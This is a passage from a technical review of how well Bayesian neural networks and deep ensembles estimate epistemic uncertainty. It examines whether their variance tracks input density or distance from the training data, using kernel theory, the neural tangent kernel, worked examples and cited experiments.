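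V(x) is the volume of the neighbourhood over which the model averages to make its prediction at x. It is the bin's volume when the model averages over bins, and about 3.5s for a one-dimensional bell-shaped kernel with standard deviation s. The product N p(x) V(x) is roughly the number of training points in that neighbourhood, so under the law the variance is the noise variance divided by the effective number of points averaged.

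The last step of the derivation replaces p(z) with p(x). This works only if the effective kernel is so narrow around x that the density hardly changes within it. Even then, the variance is a good substitute for density only if V(x) is about the same everywhere. Neither condition follows from the model being Bayesian or linear.

### Numerical checks and limits

Williams and colleagues tested the law on 1,000 points with a single input drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians. They used three linear models, each with a constant term and 16 features, which were Gaussian bumps in one model, sigmoid curves in another and polynomials in the third. They also trained a neural network with two hidden units on 200 points from a noisy sine wave. For all four models, the curve of 1/v(x) looked very similar to the density. For the Gaussian bumps, they also plotted log(1/p(x)) against log v(x), and the points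 lay close to a line of slope 1, as an inverse law requires. Other experiments with one and two inputs gave similar results.

The network result is encouraging, but Williams and colleagues obtained it by approximating the posterior with a normal distribution around one trained solution, not by using an ensemble. This approximation treats the network as a linear model for small changes to its weights, whereas the members of an ensemble can reach quite different solutions.

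They also acknowledge that the law holds at best where data are dense. They plotted the effective kernel at −0.5, between the two peaks of the density, and at 3.0, near its edge. The kernel was wide and oscillated at both inputs. At 3.0 it was largest over the dense region, so the prediction depended mostly on labels from that region. Replacing p(z) with p(x) is not justified in such cases. The law is therefore least reliable for inputs in sparse regions, which a detector most needs to flag.

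Where the law does hold, total predictive variance is mostly noise, so it would be a very insensitive measure of density. In the bin example, it is 1.01 with 99 points and 1.10 with 9, so an elevenfold drop in the number of points raises it by only 9%. Disagreement avoids this problem because it excludes the noise.

Williams and colleagues mention another difficulty with models that assume the same noise level everywhere. Suppose one region has many points and another has a single isolated point. The model estimates the noise almost entirely from the dense region. If that estimate is small, the variance of the function near the isolated point is small too, even though it is based on only one example there.

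### A straight line through two clusters

A straight line shows what happens when the effective kernel is not local. Its features are 1 and x. Suppose there are 50 training points at −1 and 50 at +1, the noise variance is 1, and there is no prior. The matrix A then has 100 in both diagonal positions and 0 elsewhere, so

$$v(x) = \frac{1 + x^2}{100}$$

The weights on the training labels explain the result:

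| Input | Training points there | Weight on each label at −1 | Weight on each label at +1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Uncertainty is lowest at 0, where there are no data, because the prediction there averages all 100 labels, while the prediction at 1 uses only the 50 labels at that point. Beyond the clusters, uncertainty rises as it should, because an error in the slope has a larger effect on predictions farther from 0. High uncertainty can therefore identify inputs outside the range of the data, but not inputs in the gap between the clusters.

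*Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (Park and Blei, 2023) explains this by showing that, in plain linear regression, v(x) is proportional to the "energy" of the input under a single Gaussian fitted to the training inputs, where energy is the negative logarithm of the density, up to a constant. The paper concludes that Bayesian linear regression gives high uncertainty to improbable inputs and low uncertainty to probable ones, which is true when the inputs form one roughly Gaussian cloud. If the inputs instead form clusters at −1 and +1, the fitted Gaussian peaks at 0, so the variance is lowest there even though the data lie elsewhere.

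Park and Blei don't expect ordinary approximate BNNs to track density. They propose network layers whose uncertainty grows with the energy of their input, so that the link to density is part of the design.

Adding x² to the straight line's features, with a prior variance of 1 on each weight, raises the variance in the gap between the clusters. The variance is now about 0.50 at 0, 0.02 at the training points and 32 at 3. At both −1 and +1, x² equals 1, so the data cannot separate the effect of x² from that of the constant term. Many curves that differ at 0 therefore pass through both clusters. Adding the same prior to the straight-line model hardly changes its variance. The training inputs are the same for both models, so the difference in uncertainty comes entirely from the functions each model allows.

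An ensemble of straight lines fitted by least squares would not reproduce even this variance. Its members would share a single best solution, as the logistic regressions of Bekasov and Murray do, so they would make the same prediction everywhere, including at 3.

### Features that vanish far from the data

Predictions from a straight-line fit are at least uncertain far outside the data. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, showed that the relevance vector machine, a popular method, can lack even this property. It is a linear model whose features are usually Gaussian bumps centred on training points, and training removes most of the bumps.

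Far from every remaining bump, all the features are close to zero, so the prediction is close to zero whatever the weights are. Model uncertainty is therefore highest near the centres of the bumps and vanishes far away, contrary to the claim that it grows with distance from the training data. This happens because the prior variance of the output is already small far from the bumps. For example, a single bump $e^{-x^2/2}$ whose weight has a prior variance of 1 gives the output a prior variance of $e^{-x^2}$, or about 0.0001 at x = 3. Data can only lower the variance, so the posterior variance cannot exceed the prior variance.

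Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela tried features that grow without limit away from their centres, but uncertainty still did not increase as it should. It did when they added a bump-shaped feature centred on the test input at prediction time. On a dataset of Boston house prices, this improved the average negative log-probability of the test labels from 0.469 to 0.408, where lower is better. A full Gaussian process, which is not limited to a small set of features, reached 0.219.

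In the bin model, by contrast, an empty bin still has a feature, and that feature's weight keeps the full prior variance. Uncertainty is high far from the data only if some feature is active there and the training data leave its weight undetermined. A neural network learns its features from the training set, so the linear theory doesn't guarantee that it will have such a feature.

### How steeply uncertainty falls with density

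Even when the effective kernel is local, V(x) usually depends on the density, so the relationship is often less steep than 1/p(x). The clearest results are for kernel regression, which is in effect linear regression with an unlimited number of features. The designer chooses a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related, and the kernel determines the features. The Bayesian version is called Gaussian process regression.

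Such a model can average over a smaller neighbourhood when it has more data near x. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) shows that, for one input and a kernel that decays exponentially with distance, the neighbourhood's width is proportional to $p(x)^{-1/2}$ once data are plentiful. Substituting this width for V(x) in the law makes the variance proportional to $p(x)^{-1/2}$ too. A tenfold drop in density then raises the variance by a factor of about 3.2 instead of 10.

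Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, obtained the same exponent from a more general theorem. They studied leverage scores, a measure of how much influence an observation has on a regression. The leverage score at x equals v(x) multiplied by N/σ². For a broad class of kernels, and in the limit where the influence of the prior vanishes, they proved that

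$$\text{leverage}(x) \propto p(x)^{\,d/(2s)-1}$$

Here d is the number of input dimensions and s describes how smooth the kernel's functions are, with s greater than d/2. The exponent is always negative, so ranking inputs from most to least uncertain also ranks them from lowest to highest density. Leverage is far higher in regions without data than inside the data. For regression, this is the strongest theoretical support for the density claim.

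The theorem has three limitations. The first is that, for some kernels, the variance depends only weakly on density when there are many inputs. For the exponential kernel, the exponent is −1/(d + 1), where d is the number of inputs. With 10 inputs, a tenfold drop in density raises the variance by 23%. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, even a drop by a factor of $10^{100}$ raises it by only 34%. A five-member ensemble could not measure such a difference reliably. Smoother kernels have exponents closer to −1, so not all kernels have this weakness.

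The theorem also assumes that the true density is available. Pauwels and colleagues found that, with a finite sample and too little regularisation, the score reflects only the positions of the individual training points. Uncertainty may then show whether an input is close to a training point, but not how probable that part of the input space is.

Finally, they conjecture that the result fails for the Gaussian kernel, one of the most widely used. In simulations with a density that changes in steps, each step affected the score well beyond its immediate area. Sollich and Williams, in *Understanding Gaussian Process Regression Using the Equivalent Kernel*, found that with this kernel the neighbourhood shrinks extremely slowly as data accumulate, in proportion to one over the square root of the logarithm of the data density. Because the neighbourhood stays wide, it is harder to treat the density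 inside it as constant, even though an almost constant V(x) might seem to favour the inverse law.

### Testing the law on a neural network

Ancell and colleagues give only weak evidence that uncertainty was inversely proportional to density on their four-pixel images. They plotted individual results and averages over ranges of density, but did not fit a curve. They also measured the standard deviation of the network's predictions, whereas the law of Williams and colleagues is about the variance. If the variance is proportional to $1/p(x)$, the standard deviation is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(x)}$.

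An exact inverse law is also impossible on part of their test set, which they drew from a grid of 20 evenly spaced brightness values per pixel. If those values include 0 and 1, about 34% of the images on the grid have at least one completely black or white pixel. These images have zero density, so the law would require infinite uncertainty for them.

Linear regression could produce a similar average trend without following the density. With a constant term and a weak prior, its variance is approximately proportional to

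$$1 + \sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{(x_i - 0.5)^2}{0.05}$$

where 0.05 is the variance of a pixel's brightness. Compare an image with one black pixel and three mid-grey ones to an image whose four pixels all have brightness 0.1. The first has zero density and a score of 6. The second has a density of about 0.085 and a score of 13.8, so the linear model is more uncertain about the image that can actually occur. Averages over ranges of density would hide reversals of this kind. The experiment therefore cannot establish that a network's uncertainty orders individual inputs by density.

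Ancell and colleagues also ran a more demanding test of detection. They generated greyscale images of 40 × 40 pixels, half of them pure noise and half with a bright spot, and trained a Bayesian neural network on 10,000 of them to predict the spot's strength. They used variational inference, a fast method that here approximates the posterior by an independent normal distribution for each weight. They then altered new images in two ways, either turning a growing share of the pixels black or white at random or blending in a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, in steps of 10%. They flagged an image if its uncertainty exceeded that of 95% of familiar images.

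The share of flagged images rose with both kinds of alteration, which supports the distance claim on average. Ancell and colleagues compared the network with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real training images from artificial ones. The two performed similarly on images with random black and white pixels, except when about 5% to 30% of the pixels were altered. The discriminator detected more of the images blended with photographs.

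For those blends, the Bayesian network's curve levelled off at 0.6 to 0.7. Ancell and colleagues interpret this as 60% to 70% of the images escaping detection, but the plot's vertical axis is the proportion classified as OOD, so the network detected about 60% to 70% and missed 30% to 40%, even though photographs look nothing like spots on a noisy background. They suggest that the photographs may be similar enough to the training images for the method to miss the difference.

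Detection improved as the training set grew from 100 to 60,000 images, and so did the accuracy of the predictions. More data had the opposite effect on the Bayesian linear layer of Li and colleagues. In the bin model, more data lower the variance in occupied bins but leave empty bins at their prior variance, so the contrast between them grows. This may explain why more data can help.

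## Very wide networks, where the Bayesian answer can be computed

If we fit an ensemble of straight lines by least squares, the members all agree because they reach the same best solution. Neural networks usually have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and the one a member reaches depends on its initial weights. For linear models, and for networks so wide that they behave like linear models, we can calculate how much disagreement this causes at any input and compare it with a true Bayesian posterior.

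### What training leaves unchanged

A linear model predicts φ(x)·w, where φ(x) is a list of fixed features and w is a list of weights. Suppose it has more weights than training examples. Each ensemble member starts from weights $w_0$ drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance s², then trains by gradient descent on the squared error.

The gradient for one training example is the prediction error multiplied by that example's features, so every step changes the weights by a linear combination of the training features. All such combinations form the span of the training features, and no step can move the weights perpendicular to it.

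Now split the features of a new input into a part inside the span, $\phi_\parallel$, and a part perpendicular to it, $\phi_\perp$. After training has converged, the prediction is

$$f(x) = \phi_\parallel(x)\cdot \hat w + \phi_\perp(x)\cdot w_0$$

The weights $\hat w$ fit the training data within the span and are the same for every member. Only the second term differs between members, and its variance is

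$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = s^2\,\lVert \phi_\perp(x)\rVert^2$$

So disagreement equals the variance of the starting weights times the squared distance of φ(x) from the span of the training features.

Suppose there is a single training example, with features (1, 0). Training fixes the first weight and leaves the second at its random starting value. A test input with features (3, 4) is 4 units from the span, so the disagreement there is 16s². At (10, 0) the disagreement is zero, because all the members have the same first weight and extrapolate it in the same way. This is true even though (10, 0) is 9 units from the training example and (3, 4) is only about 4.5 units from it.

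The span also doesn't depend on how many examples lie in each place. In the bin model, where each feature marks one bin of the input space, all members converge to the average label in any occupied bin, so their disagreement there is zero whether the bin holds 9 points or 99. Disagreement in an ensemble trained to convergence therefore distinguishes occupied bins from empty ones, but unlike the exact Bayesian variance in the same model, it doesn't rank occupied bins by density. Stopping the training early would preserve some of that ranking, because the influence of the starting weights fades faster in bins with more points.

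### From linear models to wide networks

When a network's layers are very wide, training changes each weight so little that a first-order approximation around the starting weights is accurate. The network then behaves like a model that is linear in its weights, and its features are the gradients of the output with respect to each weight. The inner product of the gradients at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel, Θ. In the limit of infinite width, Θ is the same for every random start and stays constant during training.

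He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this to write down what a very wide network predicts after training on squared error:

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + a(x)\,\big(Y - f_0(X)\big), \qquad a(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$$

Here X and Y are the training inputs and labels, and $f_0$ is the random function the network computes before training. Training corrects $f_0$ at the training inputs, and a(x) determines how much of each correction carries over to x. Where a(x) is zero, the trained network still outputs $f_0(x)$.

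If K is the covariance of the starting functions, the variance across members is

$$V_{\text{ens}}(x) = K(x,x) - 2\,a(x)\,K(X,x) + a(x)\,K(X,X)\,a(x)^{\top}$$

For comparison, the posterior variance of a Gaussian process (GP) with kernel k and noise-free labels is

$$V_{\text{post}}(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}k(X,x)$$

The first term is the prior variance at x, and the second is the reduction due to the training inputs. If the labels are noisy, one adds the noise variance to the diagonal of k(X, X).

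In the linear model, K is s² times Θ because the starting function and the gradients use the same features. The two formulas therefore agree, so each trained member is an exact draw from the posterior. For example, at (3, 4) with s² = 1, the GP formula gives 25 − 3² = 16, as before.

In a real network K and Θ differ, because K equals only the last layer's contribution to Θ and training adjusts the earlier layers too. The starting functions therefore have too little variance to match the kernel that governs training, so a standard wide ensemble, as He and colleagues explain, is not a sample from a GP posterior.

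They also prove that, with noise-free labels and unlimited members, the ensemble's variance is at least the posterior variance for kernel K and at most the posterior variance for kernel Θ. For example, suppose there is one training input and one test input, K is 1 at each input and 0.5 between them, and Θ is 2 at each input and 0.6 between them. At the test input, the posterior variance is 0.75 for K and 1.82 for Θ, and the ensemble's variance is 0.79.

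Kernel K gives the exact posterior of an infinitely wide Bayesian neural network whose prior is the distribution of the starting weights. Because of the lower limit, if a very wide ensemble is confident far from the data, this posterior is at least as confident there. Better Bayesian inference with the same prior would therefore not remove the uncertainty hole.

Two papers from 2026 extend the theory. For networks that output class probabilities, *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* finds that the spread due to random starting weights still differs from Bayesian uncertainty, but that each trained network is the most probable function under a prior centred on a different function. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, by Zanger, Wu and colleagues, connects ensembles to random network distillation, which trains one network to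 imitate another with fixed random weights and treats the remaining error as a sign of novelty. For infinitely wide networks of the same design, the expected squared error is twice the ensemble's variance. Neither this method nor the formula for $V_{\text{ens}}$ uses the task's labels, so in this limit disagreement measures only how new an input is according to the architecture's kernels.

Zanger and colleagues also show that the variance estimated from a small ensemble follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than the ensemble has members. For five members, the estimate's standard deviation is 71% of its mean.

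### Making an ensemble Bayesian

He et al. correct the mismatch by adding a fixed random function to each member before training. They build this function from the gradients of the earlier layers, so that it adds exactly the variance missing from K. Each member is then trained so that the sum of its network and its random function fits the data. In the infinite-width limit, each sum is an exact draw from the GP posterior with kernel Θ.

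On a one-dimensional problem with 20 training points in two clusters, the modified ensemble matched the exact posterior for Θ, while standard ensembles were more confident away from the data. On flight-delay records, it did slightly worse than a standard ensemble when the test data resembled the training data, but better when they came from later in the year. When networks were trained on MNIST digits and tested on a mixture of digits and letters, the modified ensemble's error was over 15% lower among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.6, but it made about 0.2% more errors on ordinary digits. It had no advantage when the training data were photographs and the unfamiliar images were house numbers.

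Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed adding an untrained random network to each member to encourage exploration. An agent that has never received a reward may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, and then has no reason to try anything new. The random networks keep the members' predictions different in places the agent has not visited. The paper proves that the method samples the exact posterior in linear models with Gaussian noise, provided that each member also trains on labels with its own fresh noise. Anchoring, which uses a penalty to pull each member's weights toward that member's own random draw from the prior, gives the same result.

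*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018) analyses anchoring without the extra label noise. When both the prior and the likelihood of the weights are normal, the ensemble's mean is correct but its variance is generally too small. For a single weight with prior variance 1 and true posterior variance v, the anchored ensemble gives a variance of v². The variance is exact for weights that don't affect the fit to the training data but may affect new predictions. The approximation is therefore better far from the training data, where detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on it most.

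The bin model shows what each repair contributes. With prior, starting and noise variances all equal to 1 and an unlimited number of members, the variances are:

| Training points in the bin | Exact posterior | Standard ensemble | Anchored | Anchored, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Anchoring restores the order of the bins, and label noise restores the exact values. Without either, the members all fit the noise in the same labels in the same way, so their disagreement doesn't reflect how many labels they averaged. This is a problem when a standard ensemble is used in place of p(x) inside the data, where regions differ only in density.

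Some papers also interpret the standard ensemble itself as Bayesian. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, treat it as a crude posterior that puts equal probability on each member's trained weights and none anywhere else. They replace each point with a narrow normal distribution over the last layer's weights, which adds a term to the epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) interprets ensembles as empirical Bayes, meaning Bayesian inference with a prior fitted to the data. Neither interpretation guarantees high uncertainty in unfamiliar regions, because the few members can make similar predictions there and a prior fitted to the training data may not be sensible elsewhere.

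### Two sources of disagreement at finite width

In a network of finite width, the gradients also vary from one random start to another, which is another source of disagreement between ensemble members. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) separates this source from the random starting function. On a two-dimensional problem with star-shaped data, disagreement from the starting function followed distance to the training points, while disagreement from the gradients followed the angle, measured at the origin, between the new input and the training points. The effect of the gradients shrinks in proportion to one over the width, but it was still noticeable in quite wide networks.

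They then trained ensembles on 1,000 images with one source removed and measured how well disagreement detected unfamiliar images. These are some of the AUROC values:

| Source of disagreement | MNIST digits against clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs against house numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs against scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.971 | 0.516 | 0.789 |
| Starting function only | 0.978 | 0.509 | 0.758 |
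| Gradients only | 0.937 | 0.562 | 0.691 |

The component that follows distance was the better detector for clothing and scenes, but not for house numbers, where all three scores were close to chance. The photograph classifiers were also poor, with accuracies of about 31% to 40%. For a much larger network trained on all of CIFAR-10, removing the starting function improved detection on most of the unfamiliar datasets. So the component with the clearest theoretical link to distance is not reliably the better detector.

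Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) are more sceptical in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. Each member in their analysis draws its own random features and trains only the weights on top of them, starting from zero. They prove that the expected prediction of a member equals the prediction of the infinitely wide model. The variance among members is therefore the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and the larger model's, so they interpret disagreement as a measure of how much the prediction would change with more capacity.

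If the features are normally distributed, the ensemble variance is still proportional to the GP posterior variance, with a factor of 1/(D − N − 1) for D features and N training points. ReLU features are not normally distributed, and with 200 of them and six training points, the two variances had substantially different shapes across the input range.

Dern and colleagues start the trained weights at zero, so their ensemble members have no random starting function. Their result therefore concerns only the disagreement that Kobayashi and colleagues attribute to the gradients, and this disagreement disappears as networks widen. Members of standard ensembles also disagree because they start from different random functions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the balance between the two sources depends heavily on the architecture and the dataset, so we cannot tell from theory alone how far the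 criticism applies to a given ensemble.

### How the kernel decides

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) computed the exact posterior for infinitely wide networks in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, as did D'Angelo and Henning in their longer paper. They used the same two-Gaussian data as in their HMC experiment. Uncertainty again did not follow the distribution of the inputs with the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network, but it did with an RBF (Gaussian) kernel.

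The RBF kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs:

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

D'Angelo and Henning write the posterior variance as

$$V_{\text{post}}(x) = k(x,x) - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i(x)\,k(x,x_i)$$

where the weights $\beta_i(x)$ depend on the data and on x. For the RBF kernel, the first term is constant. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which places a bump on each training input and adds the bumps up. Variance is then, loosely, a constant minus p(x), a gentler relationship than the inverse-density law for linear regression. It also levels off: once an input is several length scales l away from all the data, moving it farther makes almost no difference. D'Angelo and Henning add that the density estimate is likely to become much worse as the number of input dimensions grows.

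For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, the kernel is, up to a constant,

$$k(x,x') = \frac{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert}{\pi}\,\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big)$$

where θ is the angle between the inputs. Here k(x, x) is the squared distance from the origin, so the prior variance is already small near the origin and large far from it, wherever the data are. With one noise-free training point at (1, 0) and l = 1, the two kernels give these posterior variances:

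| Test input | Distance from the training point | RBF variance | ReLU variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.009 |
| (0, 1) | 1.4 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| (0, 10) | 10.0 | 1.00 | 90 |
| (10, 0) | 9.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The zero uncertainty at (10, 0) would appear in an ordinary ensemble too. Without bias terms, multiplying the input of a ReLU network by 10 multiplies its output by 10. All members that fit the label at (1, 0) must therefore make the same prediction at (10, 0), whatever their width or starting weights. Bias terms remove this exact zero, but the prior variance still grows with distance from a fixed origin, not from the data.

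Some network designs have kernels closer to the RBF kernel. For networks with cosine units, the kernel depends almost entirely on the distance between inputs when the inputs are moderately large, and their uncertainty map looked much like the RBF one. Networks built from Gaussian bumps have a similar kernel near the origin, but their prior variance approaches zero far from it, so their uncertainty decreased toward the edges of the map, as it does in the relevance vector machine.

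These patterns do not depend on infinite width. The uncertainty maps from HMC on finite networks already resembled the infinite-width ones at moderate widths.

D'Angelo and Henning also computed exact posteriors for pairs of MNIST digits, using 1,000 training images and an infinitely wide ReLU network. The most uncertain familiar digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. Because these two images are extremes, the comparison shows that the scores overlap but not how often. When they searched a flat slice through the space of images, the point of lowest uncertainty was not necessarily a familiar image.

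### Predicting labels and modelling inputs

A classifier or regression model learns p(y | x), the distribution of the label given the input. Nothing in that task requires it to learn p(x). By Bayes' rule, the posterior over weights is

$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \propto p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

The density of the inputs does not depend on w, so it cancels. The positions of the training inputs still matter, because they determine where the labels constrain the function. Whether the function is uncertain where there are no labels depends on which functions the prior allows.

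D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this with a model that allows only two functions, g and h, which differ everywhere. Once the data have identified g as the true function, no epistemic uncertainty remains at any input. For instance, let g(x) = x and h(x) = x + 1, with label noise of variance 1. If g is true and both functions start out equally probable, 20 examples between 0 and 1 typically make g about 22,000 times as probable as h. The model's epistemic uncertainty is then as low at x = 1,000 as at x = 0.5.

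If g and h really are the only possibilities, this certainty is justified, because the expected label is known even though the input is unfamiliar. The example therefore counts against using epistemic uncertainty as a density estimate, but it doesn't imply that the uncertainty is wrong. Osband and colleagues make a related point about exploration. Even in a linear problem, a density model of past inputs is a poor guide to where the reward is uncertain, because observations in one place can determine the reward in another. An agent that explored wherever density was low could waste effort on inputs whose reward it could already predict.

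Bayesian uncertainty need not grow with distance from the training data, but a suitable prior over functions can link the two. The RBF prior does so by allowing the function to take almost any value once x is far from every training input. Giving a neural network such a prior is difficult because designers choose a prior over weights, which affects functions only indirectly. D'Angelo and Henning point out that existing methods for imposing a chosen prior over functions need a specified set of inputs on which to impose it. In one example, a network matched the intended prior inside the chosen region but not outside. Unfamiliar inputs are hard to include in the specified set beforehand.

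A prior that makes uncertainty rise everywhere outside the data can also make predictions worse. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with an RBF kernel and with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel reduced the mean squared error on test data from 0.029 to 0.014 and made the training data roughly 60 times more probable (based on average log marginal likelihoods of −23.5 and −27.6). But it extended the fitted pattern to every later period, so its uncertainty stayed low far outside the range of the data and no longer reflected p(x). Knowledge that lets a model generalise beyond its training inputs necessarily reduces its uncertainty there. A forecaster may welcome this confidence, but it makes the model's uncertainty unusable as a measure of p(x).

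They also suggest a direct test of the density claim. One treats low uncertainty as high density and draws new inputs from the regions where the model is confident. If uncertainty follows p(x), these samples should look like training data. The test can reveal regions far from the training data where the model is confident, including ones missed by checking uncertainty on a few unfamiliar datasets. They found that Bayesian neural networks generally do not pass it.

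### What ordinary ensembles estimate

These calculations concern idealised networks, or posteriors that few people compute. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* measures what ordinary ensembles capture, using a frequentist view of uncertainty. In this view, uncertainty is how much a prediction would vary if the data and the training run were different.

The paper first proves that, with enough data, one can estimate Bayesian mutual information by retraining a model on randomly reweighted versions of its training set. For K classes and n training examples, both quantities approach

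$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of class k and $\sigma_k^2/n$ is the variance of its estimate. The reweighting estimate then splits into two parts. One comes from the change in the data, and the other from the random seed, which controls the starting weights and the order of the examples. A standard ensemble varies only the seed.

For each of four classification tasks, the researchers trained one ensemble on the full data and others on reweighted versions, then compared the estimates on each test input. The first two numeric columns are slopes of best-fit lines, with the seed part as the reference.

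| Task | Data part relative to seed part | Ensemble disagreement relative to seed part | Rank correlation between ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ISIC skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| AG News articles | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Ensemble disagreement was about 90% as large as the seed part and ranked inputs almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.95. This close match is not very surprising, because both quantities measure the spread between random seeds and differ only in how the training examples are weighted. The seed part was always larger, which is more informative than the close match. The study concludes that ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty.

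The share of uncertainty that standard ensembles miss varies a lot between datasets. If we add the two parts together, the slopes imply that the ensemble captured about 88% of the total for CIFAR-10 but only about half for skin lesions, the smallest dataset, with 900 training images. Much of the uncertainty in the skin lesion dataset came from which patients happened to be in the training set, and a standard ensemble can't measure this because all its members are trained on the same patients.

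The evidence for the Bayesian link is also weakest away from the data. All the comparisons use test inputs from the same tasks, and none use deliberately unfamiliar inputs. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the truth exactly and that enough data would identify a single correct setting of the weights. Under those assumptions, the formula's value shrinks in proportion to 1/n at every input, however far it lies from the training examples. Li and colleagues similarly argue that epistemic uncertainty vanishes with unlimited data. Overparameterised networks violate the second assumption, since many settings of their weights fit the data equally well. In the linear model, the directions in weight space that the data leave unconstrained are the only source of disagreement between ensemble members.

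## Two-dimensional toy problems: inputs far outside the data and inputs in gaps

The exact results for linear models and very wide networks mostly concern regression, where a member's output is its prediction. A classifier also converts its outputs, called scores, into probabilities that add up to 1, which changes how disagreement behaves far from the data. This effect is easy to see in toy problems with one or two inputs, because researchers can plot a model's uncertainty over the whole input space.

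### One network far from the data

Most of the networks discussed here use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it away from the origin along a straight line. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the scaled input eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate as α grows.

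The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If one class's score rises faster than the others, its lead grows without limit and its probability tends to 1. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives a probability of 0.993. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens along almost every line, as long as no two classes have scores with identical slopes, a condition they expect any normally trained network to meet. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only makes the probability approach 1 more slowly.

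*Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate the scope of such results, which concern ReLU networks. Tanh units, for example, level off for large inputs, so the scores approach constants and the network need not become fully confident.

### An ensemble far from the data

Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to each member of an ensemble separately. Once every member is certain, the members' own entropies are zero, so disagreement equals the entropy of the averaged prediction. That average is just the share of members that predict each class. If $n_k$ of the M members predict class k, disagreement therefore tends to the entropy of their votes:

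$$I(\alpha x) \;\to\; -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{M}\ln\frac{n_k}{M}$$

For five members, the possible values are:

| Votes | Disagreement (nats) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.500 |
| 3, 2 | 0.673 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.950 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.055 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.332 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.609 |

With two classes, only the values 0, 0.500 and 0.673 are possible. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) describes these vote patterns and shows that the smaller of the two ceilings mentioned earlier, the logarithm of the number of members and the logarithm of the number of classes, always applies.

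Disagreement can even fall as it approaches its limit. Suppose two ensembles each have five members and two classes, and a member's score is the amount by which it favors the first class over the second. In ensemble A, the scores rise with distance at rates of 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, so all five members eventually predict the same class. In ensemble B, the rates are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, so the members eventually split 3 to 2.

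| Distance | Variance of the scores, A and B | Disagreement in A | Disagreement in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.076 | 0.356 |
| 10 | 32 | 0.038 | 0.520 |
| 20 | 128 | 0.006 | 0.637 |
| 50 | 800 | below 0.001 | 0.673 |

Ensemble A is more uncertain at distance 1 than at distance 20, which contradicts the claim that uncertainty measures distance from the training data. Ensemble B fits this claim better, but its disagreement hardly changes beyond a distance of about 50.

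The variance column shows what would happen in regression, where the scores are the predictions. In both ensembles, the variance grows with the square of the distance. In the linear model that Young analyses, doubling an input also quadruples the ensemble's variance, unless the variance is zero. Along a single line, the distance claim therefore holds much better for regression than for classification. It can still fail when comparing inputs in different directions, as the earlier example with (3, 4) and (10, 0) showed.

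Decision boundaries determine how often classifiers end up like ensemble A. Suppose five members each learn a straight boundary between two classes, and the boundaries all cross at one point among the data, at angles spanning 20 degrees. Far from that point, the members' disagreement falls to zero in every direction except within two opposite wedges, which together cover 40 of the 360 degrees.

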